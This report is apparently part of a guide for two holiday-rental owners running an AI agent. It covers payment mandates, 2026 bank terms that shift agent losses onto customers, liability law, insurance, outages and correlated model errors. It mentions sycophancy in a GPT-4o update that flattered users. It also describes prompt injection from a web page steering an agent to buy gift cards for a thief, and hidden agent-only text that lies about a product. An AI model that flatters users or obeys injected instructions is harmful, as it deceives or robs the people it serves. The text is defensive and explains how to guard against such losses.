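If the agent saved its owners four hours of shopping, they paid about $16.50 for each hour, which many would accept. They might still tell it to sort by unit price or collect three quotes if the re-runs show that doing so would have avoided most of the loss.

The owners should repeat the audit whenever their provider changes the model. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's bias switched from the bottom row to the top, although the shop hadn't changed.

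## Giving the agent payment authority and settling who bears a loss

If the rental agent spends $1,500 on the wrong thing, the loss falls on the owners, the seller, the bank, an insurer or the company behind the agent. Who bears it depends on what went wrong, what the owners can prove, and how the agent paid.

### Four ways to pay

The agent could log in to its owners' bank account with their username and password. It could then do whatever they can do, and the bank would see only that someone had entered valid login details. A banking consultant quoted in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* says that old systems that check a customer's identity only at login are holding banks back.

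The agent can also pay with a card that a shop or browser has stored. It then has no access to the bank account, but it can still spend up to the card's limit. The owners could instead give it a virtual card, a separate card number that works only up to a set amount and sometimes only at one shop. The last option is a signed payment mandate.

| Method | Most the agent could spend | What the record shows |
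|---|---|---|
| Owners' bank login | Everything in the accounts | Someone entered valid codes |
| Stored card | The card's limit | Someone used the card at this shop for this amount |
| Limited virtual card | The limit on that card | The same, and that the owners set the limit |
| Signed mandate | The amount in the mandate, if the shop or bank checks it | The terms the owners signed, and what the shop agreed to sell |

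With the first three methods, the bank's records show what an agent spent but not what its owner authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes this as a central difficulty in disputes.

### A payment mandate, step by step

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 with the support of dozens of payment and technology companies. Suppose one of the rental owners wants a new washing machine and won't be available when the agent finds one. In that first version of the protocol, the purchase would go roughly like this:

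1. The agent writes down what it has understood, such as a washing machine for up to $1,500 from one of three shops, with the permission ending on Friday.
2. The owner reads this and signs it on a phone. The phone holds a secret key and uses it to calculate a signature from the text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has changed the text since. The signed text is called an intent mandate.
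3. The agent shows the mandate to a shop. The shop replies with a cart that lists the exact machine, the price and the delivery terms, and signs it, which commits the shop to those terms.
4. If the cart fits the mandate, the agent can accept it. A shop that doubts whether its machine is what the owner wants can insist that the owner confirm. When the owner is present from the start, they sign the cart themselves.
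5. A separate payment mandate goes to the card network and the bank that issued the card. It tells them that an agent took part and whether a person was there.
6. The bank approves the payment, refuses it or asks the owner to confirm. If it approves, the shop charges the card, and the signed records remain available for a dispute.

These records can settle some disputes quickly. If the shop charges $1,700 or sends a different machine, the records show that it signed different terms. If the agent buys $1,500 of gift cards, they show that the mandate was for a washing machine.

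Signatures can't prove that the agent understood the request. Suppose the owner asked for a quiet machine that fits under the worktop, and the agent wrote "compact washing machine, up to $1,500". The owner, tired, signs this, and the agent buys a machine that is five centimetres too deep. Every signature is valid, and the shop can use the record in its defence because the owner signed the agent's mistaken version of the request. The marketing professor Kacy Kim says, "Consumers approve goals, not every click" (reported in Swedish by Colliander, 2026, in *Bankerna*).

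A mandate also can't show whether the agent ignored a cheaper machine, or whether text on a web page steered it to this one. Software can compare $1,480 with $1,500, but deciding whether a machine is "quiet" takes judgement, and the model making that judgement may be the same one that misread the request.

### October 2026: banks shut out outside agents

Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse in September 2026, and within weeks several large American banks announced restrictions. JPMorgan Chase said on its third-quarter results call that it would block AI agents from client accounts because there could be thousands of "rogue agents". Bank of America told CNBC on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits until it had worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise. Citi said it did not let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions, though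 customers could still give some data-sharing services read-only access. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports all three positions.

The broker Charles Schwab took the same position that week and was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Blocking evidently didn't stop every agent, since Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that unvetted agents were getting into US bank accounts.

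### November 2026: banks put losses on customers

JPMorgan changed its terms on 27 October. Colliander reports that the revised terms forbid third parties from logging in with a customer's details, and that a customer who gives an outside AI access anyway bears all the risks and losses, even if the AI does something unintended. Bank of America warned its customers the same day not to give agents their login details.

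Citi followed in the week of 16 November. Its customers bear the damage even if the AI tool leaks their login details or is hacked. PNC changed its terms that week too, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message.

Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. In *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank tells customers that requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes firmer wording from the agreement itself, under which an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you".

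Wells Fargo also requires customers to withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof, and show it if the bank asks. They remain responsible until they notify the bank. The bank's reason is that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside its systems, where it may not see the change. A consultant quoted by Colliander asks what happens if an agent carries on even though the customer can prove it was ordered to stop. Under the terms, the customer's notice to the bank seems to decide who is responsible, so the customer should notify the bank even after switching the agent off.

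These changes largely build on earlier terms. The previous version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force from May, already made customers responsible for all actions by people they had authorised, "including those you did not want or intend". Citibank's older *Terms & Conditions* treat any access with valid codes as "duly authorized", whoever is using the system, and make business customers responsible when third parties use their codes without permission. Before November, the banks could have argued on much the same grounds that customers were responsible for what their agents did, but they have now put this in writing.

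Citi's new terms don't apply to Citi's own agents. But according to Wells Fargo's summary, a customer who lets someone else use the account is responsible for what that person does through the bank's own AI tools.

### The banks' reasons

The banks have a reasonable security argument. An agent with a customer's login can follow an injected instruction, and the bank can't easily tell the agent's payments from the customer's own. Bank of America wants a person to approve any money that leaves an account, and is working with agent developers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved.

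Banks also profit from customers who leave money where it earns almost nothing. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, while an agent could move the money into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. A balance of $20,000 would then earn at least $660 a year instead of $20. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that paying 3% on these deposits would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined profits.

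It is hard to say how much each motive counts. Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, which suggests that the security concern is at least partly genuine. But JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving idle cash. A bank that cared only about security could offer agents a separate login with a low payment limit. If the banks include this option as they develop their rules, that would be good evidence that security is their main concern.

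A common principle in the economics of law, which Guido Calabresi developed in 1970, places a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Customers can choose a low spending limit, but few can judge how well a model resists prompt injections. Banks can delay an unusual payment but can't see what the customer asked the agent to do. The agent's provider can improve the model and can often see both the request and the agent's action. On the panel that PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney similarly argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That rule works less well for OpenClaw, because no single company supplies both the software and the model.

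The terms may change. In early December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were looking into the terms, and PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether they shift losses unfairly. Digital Transactions, a payments magazine, points to earlier disputes over scams on the payment service Zelle, in which public pressure changed assumptions about which losses customers should bear.

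Federal rules have developed more slowly. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that the federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their guidance throughout the year, while state attorneys general want Congress to address them.

### When a US payment counts as unauthorised

A bank's terms can't override the law, and Wells Fargo and JPMorgan both acknowledge this in their terms. For consumers, the main US law is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which the government applies through rules called Regulation E. Customers can't waive the Act's protections.

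A transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. When a thief uses a lost or stolen card, the consumer loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering that the card is missing. After that, the limit rises to $500, and a consumer who doesn't report a fraudulent transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it can lose everything the thief takes after those 60 days.

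An exception applies if the consumer gave someone the card or login. That person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise, even if the person goes beyond what the consumer allowed. If a man gives his nephew a debit card to buy groceries and the nephew buys a television, the bank doesn't have to refund the purchase.

This rule was written for people and organisations, so it is hard to apply to a software agent. If the agent counts as someone the consumer gave the card to, its mistaken payments are authorised. If it is only a tool, like a web browser, the consumer made the payments, so they are also authorised. The consumer probably bears the loss from an ordinary mistake either way.

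Liability is less clear when an attacker hijacks the agent. The consumer can argue that the attacker started the transfer, had no authority and never received the card from the consumer. Regulation E protects people whose card details a thief obtained by fraud. The bank can reply that the attacker never had the details, and that the payment came from an agent the consumer had chosen to give them to.

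Colliander notes that no court or regulator has decided whether an agent counts as an authorised go-between. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, has warned that the general limit on consumers' liability may not apply when agents are involved. American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* also says that consumers could be left unprotected, and that liability could shift to the AI platform. Financial lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect lawsuits. In June 2026 Representative Bill Foster asked in Congress about the "legal certainty of what happens when a payment goes off the rails" (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026).

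The rental owners have less protection, because Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. For transfers from a business account, state commercial law generally lets the bank treat a payment as the customer's if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the customer had agreed to. Citibank has its customers confirm that they agree to its procedure and that it is commercially reasonable. If an agent used the owners' real login, they would have a hard time getting the money back.

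### Credit cards and chargebacks

Credit cards have different rules, which protect owners better. US law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, and the limit usually covers small businesses' cards too. But use with the cardholder's "apparent authority" doesn't count as unauthorised, so the argument about agents also applies here. One Citibank card agreement makes the holder pay for purchases by anyone they let use the account, "even if you did not intend to be responsible for those Transactions".

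A chargeback is a separate remedy in which the customer complains to the bank that issued the card, and the bank can take the money back from the merchant. The merchant may contest this with evidence. The card networks' rules allow chargebacks for fraud, for goods that never arrive and for goods that don't match their description, but not simply because the buyer, whether a person or an agent, chose badly.

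American Express lets agents pay with its cards, aims to tie each payment to the user's verified intent, and has extended its purchase protection to agents' transactions, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. In November 2026, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* described American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against an agent's incorrect purchases. Cardholders may need to check which agents and cards qualify, because an agent that just types in a card number may not.

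### British and European rules

A British or European consumer whose agent buys the wrong thing online can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether the agent misread the request. The consumer may have to pay for the return. The right doesn't cover custom-made goods, accommodation for fixed dates, or purchases by businesses. Most Americans have no similar right.

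Banks in Britain and the EU must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear the first £35 or €50, or the whole loss if they were grossly negligent. As in the United States, the hard part is deciding whether the customer consented. A bank might also argue that giving a password to an agent was grossly negligent.

Two British rules could also help. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most consumers and very small businesses that a fraudster tricks into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The rule was written for cases where the fraudster deceives the customer, so a bank might say it doesn't apply when the fraudster deceives the customer's agent. The other rule, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, covers purchases of more than £100 and up to £30,000. It makes a credit card company jointly liable with the seller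 if the seller breaks the contract or misdescribes what it sold.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A person harmed by a defective agent won't have to prove that its maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the technology makes one very hard to prove.

But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data, so it does not cover a purchase that merely wastes money. It also excludes property used only for work and data used for work. A family whose agent deletes 15 years of photos could therefore have a claim, but a rental business that loses its bookings could not. The directive also exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially, which may include OpenClaw itself. The European Commission proposed a separate law on liability for AI but withdrew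 it in 2025.

### Promises an agent makes to customers

Owners can also lose money because of what their agent tells other people. An early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement discounts, and it told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay.

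Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another. He received about C$812, including interest and fees.

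The decision doesn't bind other courts, it involved a chatbot that could only talk, and it doesn't settle whether a bank must refund a customer whose agent makes a mistake. But its reasoning would apply easily to the rental business. If the agent tells a guest that cancellation is free until the day before, and the guest books because of that, the owners will have trouble arguing that only the agent was responsible for the promise.

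### What insurance covers

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and company directors. Insurers find these risks hard to price because there is little history to go on and one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once.

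General liability insurance wouldn't have paid for the wrong washing machine anyway. It covers harm to other people, such as a guest who is hurt after the agent gives dangerous advice about the gas heater. An exclusion could cost the rental owners a great deal in a case like that, and they may miss it in a renewal notice.

A few insurers now sell insurance for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI tool performs badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance with a safety standard that agents must meet. These products are mainly for companies that build agents or use them on a large scale, so two people with a holiday flat may not find one at a reasonable price. They can still ask their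 current insurer in writing whether it covers injuries and losses caused by an AI agent.

### A disputed $1,500 purchase

Suppose the rental owners, who are in the United States, raise the limit on their business credit card for a day so that the agent can buy a washing machine no deeper than 55 cm. The next morning their account shows a payment of $1,500, but no suitable washing machine is on its way.

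In the first version, the agent misread the request and ordered a machine 60 cm deep, although the shop's listing gave the correct depth. The owners can't claim there was no contract, since nearly every state has a law that lets software make a contract without a person reviewing it. The bank will treat the payment as authorised, and a chargeback will probably fail because the machine matches its description. The provider's terms are unlikely to help much, as AI companies typically limit what they owe to roughly what the customer has paid them.

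The owners' remaining option is the shop's returns policy. If the shop takes the machine back for a $150 collection fee, they lose $150, and if it doesn't, they can sell the machine for whatever they can get. A signed mandate that included the 55 cm limit would improve their position, because the shop would then have accepted an order that its own listing contradicted.

In the second version, an instruction injected into a web page that the agent read while comparing machines led it to spend the money on gift cards for a thief. The owners can argue that the thief had no authority and that they themselves received nothing, so their loss should be limited to $50. The bank can argue that the owners gave the agent the card and must accept what it did. It is uncertain who would win. If the owners have an even chance, their expected loss is 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $1,500, or $775. Their chances would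 be considerably worse if the agent had paid by transfer from their business account.

A mandate to buy a washing machine would also help here, because it would not cover gift cards. It would help less if the thief had steered the agent to an overpriced machine in the thief's own shop, because that purchase would fit the terms the owners signed.

In the third version, the agent understood the request but the merchant lied. The listing gave a depth of 55 cm, and the machine that arrived is 60 cm deep. This is the owners' strongest case, and it hardly depends on what the agent did. They can demand a refund, and if the merchant refuses, ask for a chargeback because the goods don't match their description. They should recover the full $1,500 if they can show what the listing said when the agent bought the machine. The merchant may have corrected the listing since, so they need the copy that the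 harness saved.

This case becomes harder if the merchant put the false depth in text that only agents could read. A screenshot of the page would then show the correct figure and support the merchant. The owners would need the harness's record of the text the model received, and they would have to persuade the bank that lying to a buyer's agent is the same as lying to the buyer. That argument seems right in principle, but the bank's dispute staff may never have seen a record of this kind used as evidence.

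The card statement looks much the same in all three versions, and the owners may not know at first which one happened. They should cancel the agent's access to the card, tell the bank in writing that the agent may no longer use it, and save the harness's records before the agent runs again. They should decide what to claim only after taking these steps. If they report a hijacking and the records later show that the agent misread "55 cm", the bank will have good reason to doubt the rest of what they say.

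## Preparing for dependence on the agent and its provider

An agent that never makes a mistake can still cause losses if it suddenly stops working and its owners can't do without it. The rental owners depend on a provider that can fail or change its prices, on websites that can shut agents out, and on their own ability to run the business by hand. They are also exposed to what other people's agents do, because many of those run on the same few models. Some of these harms have already happened, while others exist only in models and warnings:

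| Dependence on | Observed | Only modelled or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Outages of several hours, sudden changes in price and access, a bankruptcy sale involving users' chats | A major model provider going offline for weeks |
| Platforms that admit agents | Amazon and several banks blocking agents, reported limits on OpenClaw in Chinese state bodies | Agents losing access to most of the web |
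| The owners' own skills | People doing worse without AI after using it, mostly in short experiments | The same loss after years of delegating office work |
| Other people's agents | One fault disrupting several AI services, different models making the same errors | Agents draining a bank or crashing a market together |

### Outages

On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT failed for many users for more than ten hours after a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from the network. Claude had several shorter failures in the second half of 2026. One lasted from 05:07 to 08:31 UTC, according to *Claude / Anthropic outage on August 24, 2026* (2026), a page from NoCrash, which sells monitoring. On the US West Coast, this was from 10:07 p.m. to 1:31 a.m. in high season, when a guest who is locked out needs a quick answer.

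NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 29, 2026* (2026) describes another failure of about two hours. It says that people who run automated processes usually learn of an outage from a customer, or hours later from a pile of failed runs. NoCrash has an interest in making this claim, but it is probably true of two owners who set up an agent so that they could stop watching.

On the morning of 23 November 2026, requests to Claude produced errors for 1 hour 18 minutes. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's notice, which listed Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so a backup model from the same company would have been little use.

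A billing fault can also stop an agent. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 2 December 2026* (2026) records 74 minutes in which purchased credits arrived late, so some customers remained blocked after paying. Owners can avoid this by keeping a reserve of about $20 instead of topping up only when the balance reaches zero.

An outage can do more damage in the middle of a job than before the job starts. If the model fails after the rental agent has moved a guest's stay but before it has told the cleaner, the calendar looks right but the flat doesn't get cleaned. When the service returns, an agent that restarts the job might pay a plumber twice. The harness should record each completed step, and the owners should check unfinished jobs after every outage.

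### What 99.5% availability means

A year has 8,760 hours, so a service that works 99.5% of the time is down for 0.005 × 8,760 hours, or about 44 hours a year. If the owners add a second provider with the same record, and the two fail independently, both are down at the same time for 0.005² × 8,760 hours, or about 13 minutes a year.

The 13-minute figure assumes that the two providers' outages are independent. If both providers rent computers from the same cloud company and all their outages start there, they fail together, and having a second provider doesn't reduce downtime. If 10 of the 44 hours come from the shared cloud, the owners still lose at least those 10 hours, no matter how many providers on that cloud they use.

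A single fault can disrupt many services at once. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted services around the world, including the AI search company Perplexity, for about 15 hours. On 18 November, a faulty file at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people for about three hours. Agents that reached the models by another route may have kept working, but someone who relied on one website as a backup for the other lost access to both.

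The agent also depends on services other than the model. Suppose the rental agent relies on a model, a mail service, a bookings service and the owners' internet connection, each available 99.5% of the time. All four work at once 0.995⁴, or about 98%, of the time, which leaves about 174 hours a year when at least one is down. A second model provider reduces only the downtime caused by model outages.

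A provider's availability figure depends on what counts as an outage. The failures of 24 August, 29 September and 23 November lasted 6 hours 46 minutes in total over about three months. If those were the only ones, Claude was available 99.7% of the time. But NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage* (2026) lists another incident that stayed open from 7 to 13 October, without stating how many people it affected. Counting all of it as downtime would reduce the figure to 93%.

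Estimating an agent's downtime from published incident durations would probably be a mistake. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 24 November 2026* (2026) lists an incident lasting 164 hours 37 minutes, in which an add-in disappeared from Microsoft Office for some people with personal accounts. Claude's main functions kept working throughout. The agent's owners can get a more useful figure by having their own harness log every failed request for three months.

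### Changes in price and access

A provider can also withdraw access or change its terms on purpose. In June 2025 Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, announced that Anthropic had cut most of its direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it removed older models from ChatGPT the same day, then restored GPT-4o for paying users after complaints. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat monthly plans to run OpenClaw, so they had to pay separately to keep their agents running.

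The change from a flat price to payment by use matters a lot for agents, because they can use far more text than a person typing questions. One OpenClaw user's agent used 2.88 million tokens in half an hour. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost $14.40, and two hours a day at this rate would cost about $1,700 a month. This case is extreme, but an owner on a flat plan may not know how close their own use comes to it. The rental owners should find out how much their agent uses in a month and what that would cost at the provider's ordinary rates.

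A provider may also change the model without changing the price. The agent then keeps running and the owners get no error message, but it may approve different refunds. The owners are unlikely to notice before a guest does unless they repeat the earlier test of past requests after each model change.

### What happened to Character.AI's chats

Character.AI ran a service where people talked with invented characters, often for months. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that the company kept every exchange on its servers, which gave it an archive it could sell. In October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or finds a buyer.

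Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of Character.AI's user data in its Chapter 11 bankruptcy (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The data included chats by 2.1 million minors. The only bidder the company had disclosed was formed the day before it was selected (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The states asked the judge to address privacy and the protection of minors before allowing any sale (Law360, *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*).

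A buyer won the platform in early December with a bid of over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026) that the service will continue and that users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The sale would therefore give adults' conversations to an owner they didn't choose. The states' objections may well have helped secure the exception for minors.

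A company's promise never to sell data protects users less than it seems to. A US bankruptcy court can approve a sale that conflicts with the company's privacy policy, after an independent ombudsman has had a chance to review it. Many policies also permit a transfer of data when the whole business changes owners, so there may be no conflict to review.

An assistant that stores its memory with the provider creates the same kind of archive as Character.AI's chatbot. It might hold guests' addresses, the owners' travel dates and a note about which neighbour has the spare key. OpenClaw keeps its memory on the owners' computer, but the model's provider may store the text of each run for a time. The owners should check how long that is, choose the shortest period available, and delete old conversations before the company runs into trouble.

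### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent that works perfectly may still be blocked from a website its user needs. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop for its user. Amazon sued because the agent entered customers' accounts without identifying itself, and on 9 March 2026 a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of those accounts.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the software works, which was the basis for the court's reasoning. Comet runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. The agent takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The federal anti-hacking law applies to whoever intentionally "accesses"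 a computer without permission. The court read this to mean a person, and because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, it found that the user was the one accessing the site.

The court also considered Amazon's claims of harm weak. It wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). On 10 September it left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

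The decision is narrow. It concerned a temporary order, so the court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win. The law firm Cooley points out in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that a more independent agent, or one whose maker's servers contact the website themselves, could lead to a different result. An agent that runs entirely in its provider's cloud might therefore get less protection than one on its owner's machine. The court also left open claims based on a website's terms of service.

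Amazon took up that option on 21 September with an amended complaint, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The ruling depended heavily on technical facts, so the accusation could matter as the case continues in the lower court. Around the same time, Amazon blocked Meta's assistant Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from it. Muse users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see people's passwords.

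Perplexity's victory gives users limited protection. It limits one legal claim against the maker of an agent, but doesn't oblige a shop to serve the agent, and Amazon also bases an argument on the conditions its customers accepted. Several banks have also closed their accounts to outside agents. If the rental owners buy all their linen from one shop through an agent, they should keep a login they can use themselves and know of a second supplier.

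### China's limits on OpenClaw

An employer or a government can block an agent even faster than a shop can. In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) adds that several had to tell their superiors about existing installations so that these could be checked for security and possibly removed. For some staff, the ban also covered personal phones on the employer's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

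These details come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and Reuters could not immediately verify them (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). Official statements from the same days are consistent with them. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* mentions guidelines published by a national database of software flaws and a separate warning from the central bank about AI in finance.

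The restrictions applied to state bodies, and several local governments were promoting businesses built on OpenClaw at the time. But an office worker who had given an agent six months of correspondence and routines could have lost the agent within days, for reasons unrelated to how well it worked.

### What people can still do without AI

An outage matters less to people who can do the agent's work themselves. Several studies have tested how well people perform after losing access to AI that had been helping them.

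In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in an exam without AI. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. They did 127% better in practice than the students without a chatbot, and about as well as them in the exam.

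*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar effect in 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and those without one averaged 67%, a fairly large difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. Within that group, people who asked for explanations tended to score better than those who simply had the assistant write the code. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so part of the difference within the group may be because keener learners were more likely to ask for explanations.

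These people were learning something new, whereas the rental owners already know their business. A study of experienced doctors is closer to the owners' position. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before the centres introduced AI assistance and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The study did not assign its subjects at random, and the patients or the workload may also have changed, so AI might not explain the whole drop.

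Some skills may fade more than others when people rely on automation. In 2014 Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and turned off various kinds of automation. The pilots still handled the aircraft well, even when they seldom practised it, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what came next and noticing failed instruments.

If office work is similar, the owners will still be able to write emails after a year with the agent. They are more likely to lose track of the overall situation, such as which cleaner has a key and which guest is still waiting for a refund. They would then also be worse at reviewing the agent's requests, because they can't spot an odd cancellation if they no longer know the bookings. None of these studies followed people who had delegated administration to an agent for years, so we can only guess how much the owners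 would lose.

### When many agents make the same mistake

A fault in a model, provider or add-on that thousands of agents share can make them all fail at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which shows how far one change can spread even without AI. An update can also change a model's behaviour for many users at once, as in April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

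Choosing a different model from everyone else gives only limited protection against making the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four possible answers, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most accurate models also made similar errors across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

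This weakens any arrangement in which one model checks another. If each is wrong with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both are wrong at once with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). Suppose each misjudges 10% of refunds. If their errors are independent, a bad refund gets past both 1% of the time. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, that rises to 5.5%. The second model then catches nearly half of the first one's errors, but owners who assumed the errors were independent would expect it to catch nine in ten.

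The multiple-choice results don't show how often agents take the same harmful action in real accounts, and nobody has published a good measurement of that. Stein observes that some regulators already monitor how much critical organisations depend on a few models, and suggests that regulators also track which tools those organisations' agents can use.

### Deposits and markets

Regulators worry about agents acting alike most of all in finance. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023, and regulators closed it the next morning. Those customers were people using phones and computers, and many of them knew each other or had the same investors. Agents could react in seconds, at night and without talking to anyone, and Stein mentions the possibility of "agent bank runs".

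The risk comes more from agents moving money at the same time than from the average amount they move. For example, a bank might have $10 billion in deposits, $2 billion of which is controlled by customers' agents, and $1.5 billion in ready cash. If each agent independently has a 10% chance of moving its money on a given day, about $200 million leaves daily and other deposits can replace it. If the agents share a model and all move their money in response to a signal that appears one day in ten, the average is still $200 million a day. But the whole $2 billion leaves on the day the signal appears, and the bank runs out of cash.

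The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge risks in the same way, and that AI could push traders into similar positions. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, had raised similar concerns in November 2024 about shared suppliers and markets moving together. In February 2025, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described a scenario in which agents seeking profit follow the same strategies and inflate bubbles.

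There is some evidence against the simplest version of this fear, that agents will follow the crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists at the Federal Reserve, repeated classic herding experiments with language models as the traders. The models relied more on their own private information than people do and copied the crowd less. They could still herd when their instructions steered them towards maximising profit and following others was profitable. Agents may also act alike without copying anyone, because they read the same news and reason about it in the same way. These experiments were not designed to measure that.

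A run or crash caused by AI agents has so far been modelled but not observed. US deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so the rental owners are unlikely to lose their savings that way. Their payments could still be frozen for a few days, but they could cover that by keeping enough cash at a second bank to pay the cleaners for a month.

### Three exit tests

The owners can find out how dependent they are by leaving the agent briefly, at a time they choose.

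The owners can begin by exporting the agent's memory. With OpenClaw they copy a folder of text files, and with a hosted assistant they use whatever export the provider offers. Before handing the copy to another company, they should check it for passwords and door codes. The copy may be incomplete or make sense only to the old software, so they should test it by giving it to a different agent that has no access to their accounts. They can ask that agent ten questions they know the answers to, such as which cleaner has a key, what the late-checkout policy is, and which guest is allergic to feathers. They should record any facts it misses in a plain document that they keep themselves.

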